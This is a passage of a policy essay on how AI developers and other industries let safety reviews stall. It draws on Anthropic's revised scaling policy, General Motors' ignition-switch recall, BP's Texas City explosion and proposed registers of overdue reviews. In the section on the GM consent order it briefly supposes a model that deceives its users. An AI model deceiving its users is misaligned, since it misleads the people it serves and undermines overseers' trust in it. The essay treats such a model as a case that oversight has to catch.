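Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For very capable models, the company still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and it can't yet match them. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the same position.

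Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. GovAI's analysts were somewhat negative about the change at first but became more positive. They argue that keeping the pledge would have forced Anthropic to fall behind or invoke an exception in its own policy, which would have tempted it to play down the risk. They thought it was better to admit the constraint and publish more, particularly about models that only staff use.

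If a finding in the worked example cost the developer 30 instead of 100, because it led to a frank public report and some affordable safeguards, testing would cost 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 11, slightly less than the 12 for deferring. The developer would then test without any presumption, and would no longer gain by testing weakly.

But only 30 now goes to treating the danger. If it needed 100, the public has learned of a danger that the company hasn't removed, and the benefit depends on whether anyone else acts. GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would have the same effect as a pause. Karnofsky thinks a pause might not have much effect either. There may be a long period when Anthropic can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous, and he expects that a company that paused during that period would look alarmist while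 its rivals carried on.

GovAI also reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. The old policy included an escape clause in a footnote, but Anthropic had given the impression that the pledge was binding and didn't correct it. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without publishing more in return.

The episode also shows a weakness in voluntary rules: the company that must act on a finding can rewrite the rule that requires it to act. Anthropic changed its rule openly and, by its own account, before it reached the higher thresholds. Another company could do so just as the requirements take effect. A presumption that applies when a review is overdue will probably work only if it is in a law or contract that the developer can't change alone.

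Anthropic's record since February gives the new approach some support. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal for the company to find ways around its own filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic met that goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays". So a company can still choose to slow down without a binding pledge.

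But Amodei said no safety or security risk had prompted the delay, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do after a bad finding. He still rejects a general pause in AI development because he thinks AI can be built safely, but he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise has the same weakness as the old pledge, because it takes effect only if the company reaches a conclusion it has strong reasons to avoid.

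Amodei now also wants the law to require risk assessments, including for models used inside companies, and testing by government agencies or third parties. This partly addresses GovAI's complaint that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Such a law would also make it harder for any developer to choose not to learn about its models' risks.

### Delays with innocent causes

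Many reviews run late for reasons unrelated to avoiding a finding, such as a shortage of skilled people. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and the company found that this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its testers were working to draw out the model's full abilities. It disclosed the lapse that October, when it published a new policy that lengthened the interval to six months.

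A strict deadline with no extensions would have penalized better work in that case. A register is more useful because it shows managers which reviews need the same people, and a short extension with a recorded reason does little harm. But staffing is partly the company's choice. During the current delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. A company that blames a staff shortage for its late reviews should be able to say what it has done about the shortage.

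Sometimes the test itself isn't good enough. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. A deadline can't produce a better test, but it can force a decision without one. A presumption can too, but in the worked example it would make a developer with no usable test pay 100 despite a 70% chance that nothing was wrong. That may be reasonable for biological weapons and excessive for a milder risk. Notice to a regulator helps in a different way, since reports of the same missing test from several developers would show where research money should go.

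New models also arrive before some studies of older ones finish. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its longer biology studies ended. More staff would only partly solve this, because laboratory work takes time. The developer can set a deadline for a provisional decision based on the evidence it has, then update it when the study ends. The register should record which version of the model each review covers, so nobody mistakes a finished study of an old model for a review of the new one.

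A developer that is putting off a review on purpose needs a deadline with real consequences for missing it, and someone outside the company who can judge the quality of the tests.

A deliberate delay can look the same to outsiders as an innocent one for months. A useful clue is whether the company keeps using the model in the meantime, because in the worked example the developer benefits from deferring the review only if it does.

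## When a review becomes due

A deadline for a review doesn't prevent delay if the company also decides when the period starts. A company with 60 days to finish can put off the first day for as long as it likes.

Some rules count the deadline from when somebody at the company discovers a possible problem. US nuclear suppliers, for example, have 60 days from discovery to evaluate a suspected defect. Other rules, including US car law, count from when the company formally determines that the problem is real. The deadline can also depend on an event or date unrelated to anyone's opinion of the danger, such as a product launch or six months since the last review.

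Starting the clock at discovery gives the earliest warning, but it brings in false alarms, and people can argue about whether an odd test result or a customer complaint counts as a discovery. Starting at determination avoids the false alarms, but a review ends with a determination, so the clock limits delays only after the company has reached its conclusion. A fixed event or date is easy for outsiders to check, but it may come too late or force a review when nothing has changed.

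### The General Motors ignition switch

Under US law, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator, within five working days of that decision. The best-known failure of this rule involved a cheap ignition switch in several small General Motors (GM) cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and in some crashes the airbags didn't inflate.

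GM had warnings before it sold any of these cars. A 2001 report on the pre-production Ion noted problems with the switch. In February 2002 GM approved the switch even though samples fell below its own specification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Pattern’ of problems seen in GM cars, but regulators declined to act* (2014). In November 2004 GM opened an engineering inquiry into a complaint that a driver's knee could switch off a Cobalt.

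GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes how the 2004 inquiry went to two committees that considered changes to cars already in production. One included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would notice when a fault in one system affected another. On 1 March 2005 this committee received a presentation listing two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The day before, GM had told dealers, but not drivers directly, that drivers might turn off the ignition by accident and should take unnecessary items off their key chains.

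GM's engineers closed the inquiry because they found no acceptable business case for any of the fixes, according to documents that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) collected. The company also turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

The engineers had misunderstood the problem. They knew that the cars stalled but didn't consider it a safety issue. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that they didn't realise the airbags would fail to deploy once the key had moved (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They classed the fault as an annoyance and debated whether fixing it was worth the money, so nobody had a reason to ask whether the five-day period had begun.

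GM's habit of avoiding certain words made a determination even less likely. A draft bulletin said that the cars could "stall", but GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that employees routinely avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014), Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said that GM's training materials discouraged staff from writing words such as "defect" and "dangerous". If a legal duty begins when a company concludes that it has a safety defect, it is hard to show that the duty has begun when staff never write those words.

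### Nine more years

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number, so investigators spent years trying to understand why later cars with apparently the same switch had such different accident records. By 2007 some GM staff had noticed that airbags in Cobalts weren't deploying, and people outside GM had already connected this to the switch. According to Friedman, a supplier told GM in 2009 that the airbags worked only with the key in "run". In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned that it might face punitive damages for leaving the problem so long. Valukas testified that the investigation still "languished", and that it lost more time when the engineer falsely told colleagues he had never changed the switch.

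In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two versions of the switch apart and compared them, and GM staff finally understood what had happened. It took GM another ten months to recall the Cobalt. In December a GM committee recommended a recall to the executives who had to approve it. The executives met on 17 December but didn't agree to report the defect. They didn't meet again until 31 January 2014, when they agreed to report it. GM notified NHTSA on 7 February.

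The length of the delay depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Date | Time until GM notified NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| First written warning about the switch | 2001 | More than 12 years |
| Engineering inquiry opens | November 2004 | More than 9 years |
| GM knows the switch can disable airbags, according to prosecutors | Spring 2012 | About 20 months |
| Executives agree to report the defect | 31 January 2014 | 5 working days |

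If the deadline is counted from the executives' decision, GM reported on the last permitted day. Insurance Journal (2014) describes 11 years of missteps by GM employees and officials, almost all of them before that decision.

### How the issue stayed in committees

Valukas wrote that GM's faulty ignition switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he couldn't identify any actual decision-maker, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) from NAFUSA, an association of former US federal prosecutors. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes him on two gestures that employees had names for. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that someone else was responsible.

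Each committee could truthfully say that the matter was in progress. A register entry with one owner and a due date would have been awkward for all of them, but it would have helped only if someone had classified the stalls as a safety matter.

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but federal prosecutors took a harsher view a year later. They accused GM of concealing the defect from NHTSA from spring 2012 onwards (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). They said staff had kept the airbag investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until GM could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. Meanwhile, GM dealers were selling used cars with the switch and certifying them as safe. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect, forfeited $900 million and accepted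 an independent monitor, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the charges.

Valukas's law firm already worked for GM, so the prosecutors' account is preferable where the two conflict. But the accounts mostly describe different years. Until about 2011 the main problem was confusion, and after that enough people knew about the defect. If a rule had set a deadline running from discovery, GM's would have started by 2012 at the latest. It might not have started in 2005, when the engineers thought the defect was only an inconvenience.

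NHTSA also missed opportunities in how it analysed the information it had, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). So a company still has a duty to reach a conclusion when a regulator has access to the data.

### The 2014 consent order

In NHTSA's May 2014 *Consent Order*, GM admitted failing to report the defect within five working days. Neither side argued that the five days had started on 31 January. GM paid $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. The recall covered 2.19 million vehicles in the United States, so the penalty came to about $16 per vehicle. GM also agreed to pay $7,000 a day for answering NHTSA's questions late.

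The other terms are more useful as a model. The order barred GM from delaying a meeting to decide on a recall on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the precise cause of a defect, found a remedy or prepared a plan. A conscientious engineer would give these excuses, and they resemble the reasons that prosecutors later described. The order also told GM to reduce the number of steps before a final recall decision.

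The ban restated what the law already required. A US appeals court had ruled in 1975 that the regulator can establish a defect from a part's record of failures without giving an engineering explanation, and NHTSA (2016) repeated the point in guidance on automated driving. An AI developer could adopt the same ban almost word for word. Its review committee would then have to meet and decide what to do about a model that deceives its users, even if nobody knew why.

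For a year, GM also had to meet NHTSA every month to discuss new dealer bulletins, decisions about warranty claims and potential defects. Each month it had to supply a written list of every safety issue that its investigators or safety organisation were considering in cars already on the road, whether or not anyone had decided that the issue was a defect. Friedman called this level of reporting unprecedented.

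GM's list had to include the affected models and a description of each issue, but not the date the issue opened or when GM expected to decide, so NHTSA had to compare one month's list with the next to see which issues were stuck. NHTSA could extend the monthly meetings for up to three years, but the order has no provision for extending the list requirement.

### Makers that should have known

US courts have ruled that a manufacturer can't escape its obligations by declining to decide whether a defect affects safety. Jackson (1987) restated this rule from an earlier case in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, which concerned a GM car. The duty to notify applies if the manufacturer determined, or should have determined, that the defect existed.

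GM still won the case in which the government alleged that 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars" had rear brakes that locked too early and made them skid. GM's own test drivers had reported lockups before the launch, and a GM task force had investigated and recommended going ahead. But Judge Jackson found that the cars were no more likely than others to have skidding accidents. He wrote that the internal documents might have shown what GM knew if the government had proved a defect. Without that proof, they showed only that engineers had disagreed about the brakes.

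The government had sued in August 1983, the trial took 113 court days, and Jackson ruled in April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that an appeals court upheld the decision the following March. Enforcing a "should have determined" standard is therefore slow, and it works only after the regulator has proved the danger. A regulator that accused an AI developer of ignoring a dangerous ability would have to show that the model had it by doing the review the developer left unfinished, perhaps years later and on a model no longer in use. If the deadline ran from a fixed date, the regulator would only have to prove that date.

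In practice carmakers still have a good deal of control over the timing. In *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, the law firm Honigman advises clients that the standard is what they knew or should have known, but that the five days usually start when the people authorised to make the decision have made it.

### What followed the order

GM completed the three-year order in 2017. It proposed a more voluntary arrangement, with monthly meetings with senior NHTSA officials and quicker discussions when needed, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017). By then the defect had been linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries, up from the 13 deaths GM had counted at the time of the recall. The ban on delaying decision meetings remained in place after the order ended, as did GM's commitments to protect employees who report concerns and to train employees to write plainly about defects.

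NHTSA later imposed a $165 million penalty on Ford, the agency's second largest ever, partly for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too late. The penalty was nearly five times GM's, but in both cases the regulator argued after the fact about when the company should have decided.

### Triggers for AI reviews

AI developers start most of their reviews at fixed events, before anyone has reported harm. This avoids the worst of GM's problem, as long as the company doesn't get to decide whether the event has happened. The usual triggers differ a lot in how much discretion they leave the company.

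A developer knows a model's training compute in advance, so it can schedule tests during training. But a model can also improve through better algorithms, further training on particular skills, new tools or more time to work on each question. Google's Deep Think release, for example, brought a large jump in reasoning scores that Google attributed to a mode of an existing model. A rule based on training compute alone would probably not have triggered a review.

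Elapsed time is the simplest trigger, and it makes a review due even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a fixed schedule doesn't depend on what the developer has built. A review every six months might examine a model that hasn't changed, or take place five months after a model was changed.

SB 53's best-known duty requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Outsiders can see a release, and the company wants it to happen, so nobody needs to prove that the duty has begun. But the developer can publish the report on launch day, when it is hard to change course.

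SB 53's release trigger applies only when a developer makes a model available to someone outside the company. For internal use, large developers instead send the state summaries of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A review required before internal use, like the one OpenAI said in November that it now requires, would come due much earlier, but it is hard to decide where testing stops and use begins. Granting access to the hundredth employee would be a cruder trigger than "extensive" use, but it could be checked against the company's access logs.

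### What "material" leaves to the developer

The EU code combines several of these triggers. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves and carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Once the model is on the market, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. Examples include a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident, and new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading.

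If the developer deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If a new assessment is needed for another reason, the developer has a reasonable time to finish it after becoming aware of that reason. As a backstop, updates are due at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions.

The developer first decides whether a change is material. Suppose it updates a model every month, and each update makes the model 10% better at some dangerous task. No single update looks material. After six months the model is 77% better, and no review has become due unless the six-monthly backstop applies. The developer can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it fully reviewed and by setting a numerical threshold for material changes in advance.

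A numeric threshold has problems too, because any measure of ability is imperfect and a developer can tune a model to stay just under it. A vague term can also catch changes that nobody foresaw. But GM's engineers in 2005 would have said, sincerely, that they had no reasonable grounds to believe there was a safety problem. A trigger based on judgement therefore needs a fixed one as a backup, and somebody should record each decision that a change isn't material so that an investigator can review it later.

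### Anthropic's change of trigger

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" during training, as well as every three months. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and training efficiency, so doubling both counted as a fourfold increase. In 2024 Anthropic changed the rule to require a full assessment when a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of further training and better elicitation techniques had built up.

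This handled gradual change well, since the comparison was always with the last model Anthropic had fully assessed. But outsiders couldn't check the comparison, because Anthropic didn't publish the figures they would have needed, and effective compute is an estimate that depends on how the company measures efficiency.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced this trigger with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anyone can tell from the date whether a report is late. Each report covers many models, so a new model doesn't need to pass a threshold before Anthropic has to consider it.

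The change leaves a gap between reports. A much more capable model could appear a week after one Risk Report and not be covered until the next, almost six months later. Anthropic's 30-day promise for riskier internal models partly covers this gap, but the 30 days start only after a determination, as GM's deadline did. The promise would be stronger if the 30 days started when Anthropic first gave the model to its staff, with a short analysis due even if nothing important had changed.

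### Changing the trigger itself

A developer can also rewrite the framework that contains its triggers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how visible such changes are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger or threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of the change.

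Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not clearly disclose 64% of the changes. They omitted 30% entirely, and for the other 34% they mentioned the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not clearly disclose 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half. This is a fairer picture of where the frameworks are heading overall, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

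Several of the changes affect when a review becomes due or what counts as crossing a threshold. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later replaced the number and dates with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI added a footnote saying that a model derived from one below its High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the footnote. A developer could have good reasons for either change, but someone relying on the announcement wouldn't know to ask for them.

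The study has important limits. Claude models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes. No second person coded the documents independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policies supplied two of the eight pairs. The models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a developer had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced", so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, 49% were not clearly disclosed.

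The 64% figure also leaves out revisions at both extremes of disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no disclosure rate. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, showing every edit. Zhu checked one of these copies and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear in the ordinary changelog and version history. Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision, and didn't clearly disclose 58 of that version's 86 material changes.

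SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't define the term. The EU code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet both duties by describing a theme, and proposes requiring it to list each material change and its direction. The undisclosed share was 60% in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. There is no sign so far that the law has helped, but eight pairs are too few to tell.

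A list would also help establish when a review was due. Zhu's collection includes nine files that developers later replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. If a trigger changes in this way, an investigator needs to know which text was in force on the day the model was released or put to use.

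## Tracking open reviews inside the company

The register of open reviews is the easiest of the three safeguards to set up because a company can do it without a new law or a regulator. The other two, deadlines and notice to a regulator, depend on it, since nobody can enforce a date or report a late review without knowing the review exists. A list of topics without dates, like the one General Motors had to give its regulator, isn't enough.

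### What each entry should hold

Suppose a developer gives a new programming model to all its engineers on 12 January, and its framework makes wide internal use a trigger. By 30 June the review is still open, and its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry on 30 June | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and date | All engineers got access, 12 January | The review is 169 days old |
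| Versions | Model as of 9 January, framework version 3.2 | Whether the review still covers the model in use, and under which rules |
| Owner | One named person | Whom to ask |
| Original due date | 12 March | The review is 110 days late |
| Extensions | To 30 April, then to 31 July. Reason both times: "no adequate autonomy test". Approver: head of product | Nobody has solved the problem that caused the first delay |
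| Use in the meantime | 900 engineers, daily | This is deferral, because the model is in use |
| Condition for closure | A signed decision to accept the risk or restrict the model | Whether a later closure is genuine |

The original due date has to stay in the entry. If each extension overwrites it, this review will look a month early instead of 110 days late. The entry also needs the framework version because the rules change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a review that started in March could outlast several of them.

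The owner should fill in the line about use from the company's access logs rather than from memory. The owner should also write the condition for closure on the day the review opens, because a condition written later will tend to describe whatever the team has managed to do.

### Why the average misleads

Managers with many reviews to watch will want a single figure, but the average time to finish can mislead them because it leaves out reviews that are still open. Suppose twelve reviews have come due at a developer. Eight closed after an average of 20 days, and four have been open for 200 days. The average time to finish looks excellent, even though a third of the reviews are unfinished.

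Finishing an old review also makes this average worse. If the team finishes one of the four old reviews today, the average doubles to 40 days (8 × 20 + 200, divided by 9). A manager who is judged on this average has a reason to leave the old reviews unfinished.

Medical statisticians handle this problem with a standard method called survival analysis. Some patients in a drug trial are still alive when it ends, so averaging only those who died would make survival look too short. Researchers therefore count the time they observed every patient. Counting the reviews the same way gives 8 × 20 + 4 × 200 = 960 days of open review, or an average of 80 days across the twelve reviews so far. The true average must be higher because four reviews are still running.

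A more informative figure is the share of reviews still open at each age, which statisticians calculate with the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose each of the eight took exactly 20 days. All twelve reviews are open until day 20, and a third are open from then through day 200. Now add three new reviews that began ten days ago. Seven of the fifteen are unfinished, or 47%, but that figure is unfair to the developer because three of them have barely started. The Kaplan–Meier method counts the new reviews only up to day 10, their current age. At day 20 it compares the eight closures with the twelve reviews that reached that age, so the share still open remains a third.

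The same data suggest that the four old reviews differ from the eight that closed. In the first 20 days, the original twelve reviews produced one closure for every 30 days of open review, added up across all the reviews. The remaining four then stayed open for another 180 days each, or 720 days in total, without a closure. At the earlier pace, a review would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of staying open that much longer. The four may need long laboratory studies, or somebody may not want the answer, and only the recorded reasons can help a manager tell which.

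A developer with twelve reviews could see the problem in a list sorted by age, without any statistics. The calculation becomes useful when a developer has dozens of reviews or reports a single number to its board.

### Overdue safety actions at an oil refinery

Chemical plants have measured overdue safety work for decades. US rules require them to analyse how a fire, explosion or toxic release could happen, and companies track the resulting fixes as "action items". The best-documented failure is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined the refinery's records in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

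BP's auditors had found in 2001 that 9% of the recommendations from these analyses were still open, and that 15% of the open ones were past their due dates. So only about 1% of all the recommendations were officially overdue, even though some of the open ones dated from 1993.

The refinery aimed to close 90% of its process-safety actions. It closed 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The overall rate also obscured the worst category, actions from investigations of earlier incidents, of which the refinery had closed only 33% by the end of 2004.

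The closest parallel to an AI review is BP's safety review of trailers near the unit that exploded. BP required this review, which it called "management of change", before anyone put a temporary building there. In September 2004 staff began one for a large office trailer. Nobody on the team knew how to do the required analysis of its location, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Under BP's procedure, the change couldn't go ahead until the team had resolved every action item, but contractors moved in that November. When the unit exploded, two items were still open and the responsible superintendent had never approved the review. All 15 people who died were in or around trailers.

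A BP safety group already tracked open items from these reviews in an electronic database, but an open item didn't stop anyone from moving into the trailer. An AI developer could prevent this by connecting its register of reviews to the system that gives staff access to models, so that a new model stays locked until its review is closed or somebody with authority records an exception.

The refinery also put nine more trailers in the same area without starting a review for any of them. A register can't show a review that nobody opened, so someone has to compare it with an independent list. For an AI developer, that would be a list of the models its staff can actually use.

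### Paperwork and premature closure

A common objection to registers is that people fill in the fields instead of doing the work, and close unfinished reviews when pressed to reduce the number of open items. What happened at the Texas City refinery strongly supports this objection. Its maintenance software let staff close a job order even if nobody had done the job, and the process included no check. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which people ticked off a task and then stopped paying attention to the risk.

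Bonuses make closure rates harder to interpret. The refinery's process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it toward bonuses. The bonus may have made managers do the work, or it may have made them close items on paper, and the figures fit both explanations. An AI developer probably shouldn't pay people for closing reviews, because a review is easier to close badly than a repair, and a bad closure is harder to spot.

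A better protection is to have someone other than the owner decide whether the review is finished, using the condition written at the start. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board makes a recommendation, the recipient does the work and the board decides whether it is good enough. The board closed a recommendation to BP's directors almost six years after issuing it, once it was satisfied that BP was reporting process-safety indicators to senior executives and using them (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2013). The board's entry for the recommendation gives the recipient, the date of issue, the new status and the date the status changed.

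Random checks help too. If a developer closed 20 reviews in a year and five of them were hollow, an auditor who re-examined five at random would find at least one hollow review about 80% of the time.

Strict rules for closing items don't make anyone act, though. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after the Texas City refinery explosion, and two decades later all but one were closed. The open one asks the federal workplace safety regulator to revise its process-safety rule, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. The regulator still hasn't done so, even though anyone can see that the recommendation is open.

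A register is also evidence that a court can demand, which gives a company a reason to keep it vague. GM's staff learned to avoid the word "defect" for similar reasons. If the access system automatically creates an entry whenever a trigger occurs, nobody can leave it out. The owner can still write a bland reason for the delay, but the dates will be accurate.

### Who can grant more time

Managers at BP's Texas City refinery knew which safety actions were late, but BP's auditors found in 2003 that the refinery let actions become overdue and "remain in that status without intervention". Escalation by age is meant to prevent this by automatically sending a late review to more senior people. For example, a review might go to the owner's manager on its due date, to the executive in charge of safety 30 days later and to a board committee after another 30. The right intervals are a matter of judgement,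 but they should be shorter when the model is already in use. An extension shouldn't restart the count, or a team could keep a review from ever reaching the board by extending it repeatedly.

The head of product should have no authority to extend or close a review, because they have a reason to leave it open once the model is in use and to rush it when it is holding up a launch. Whoever approves extensions will still need to hear how a delay would affect the product.

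An independent approver may know less about the model, or may find it easiest to approve every extension. Reporting the number of extensions and the reasons for them to the board would make that habit visible, but it won't help if the board also has an interest in delay. BP's board had a committee that monitored safety, yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's chief executive and directors "did not exercise effective safety oversight". BP's executives told the Texas City refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25% despite three major accidents there in 2004.

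### What the EU code requires

The EU's rules come closest to this separation of roles. Measure 8.1 of the EU code, in Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), divides responsibility for a model's risks into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to the executives who run activities such as research and product development.
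- Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning checks for the board that the whole system is adequate, belongs to someone like the head of internal audit.

The code presumes that a signatory that follows this arrangement has met the measure, so a company can still argue that a different arrangement meets it. Smaller companies get a lighter version. Measure 8.1 doesn't mention extensions, but the monitoring executive is the natural choice to approve them.

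Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. They must do this every 12 months from the time they put a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. Each assessment must cover every instance of non-adherence since the last assessment and the reasons for it. If signatories risk breaking the framework again, they must also plan how to prevent it.

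The annual assessment would catch a review that missed a date set in the framework. If the framework sets no date, a stalled review may not count as non-adherence. A review that stalls just after one assessment could wait almost a year for the next. The company assesses itself, and Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates but not to the assessment.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the code. They needn't keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. That saves work, but it falls well short of a register. A record of decisions has no entry for a decision that nobody has made, and a company that assembles its records after a request may struggle to reconstruct when a review started or who extended it.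 The code's introduction makes the same argument about serious incidents. It says that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of one, so companies must keep records beforehand.

### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their frameworks, but it leaves the choice of practices to them and doesn't require a register of open reviews. It does give some employees a way to raise a stalled review. The enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires a large developer to provide a reasonable internal process for certain employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and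 its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

The channel covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include the testers who know a review has stalled, but probably not an engineer who only uses the model. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

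The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Missing a date set in the developer's framework counts as breaking the law, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. If the framework sets no date, the employee may have to argue that the model is dangerous without the review that was supposed to determine whether it is.

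The California Legislature also set no deadline for the company's investigation. A company could send monthly updates for a year saying it was still investigating. But by then its directors would have received the same complaint about four times, and would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known about it.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers publish little about how they track open reviews. Anthropic evidently checks some of its work against due dates, since it reported the evaluation round that ran three days late in 2024. But the companies' published frameworks and risk reports mostly describe who decides and what they decided, and don't show how many reviews are open or how old the oldest is.

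For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent AI companies a survey of 34 questions, none of them about open or overdue reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The closest question was about how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully done so, and OpenAI that the work was in progress. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". Companies choosing that option were asked to name the missing parts and say when they expected to finish them, but neither company's published answer includes this information.

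OpenAI also said that outside testers finished their safety tests after many of its teams had access to the model for normal use. A register of open reviews would have shown that the model was in use before those tests were finished. It isn't clear whether the review that OpenAI now requires before internal use includes the outside tests.

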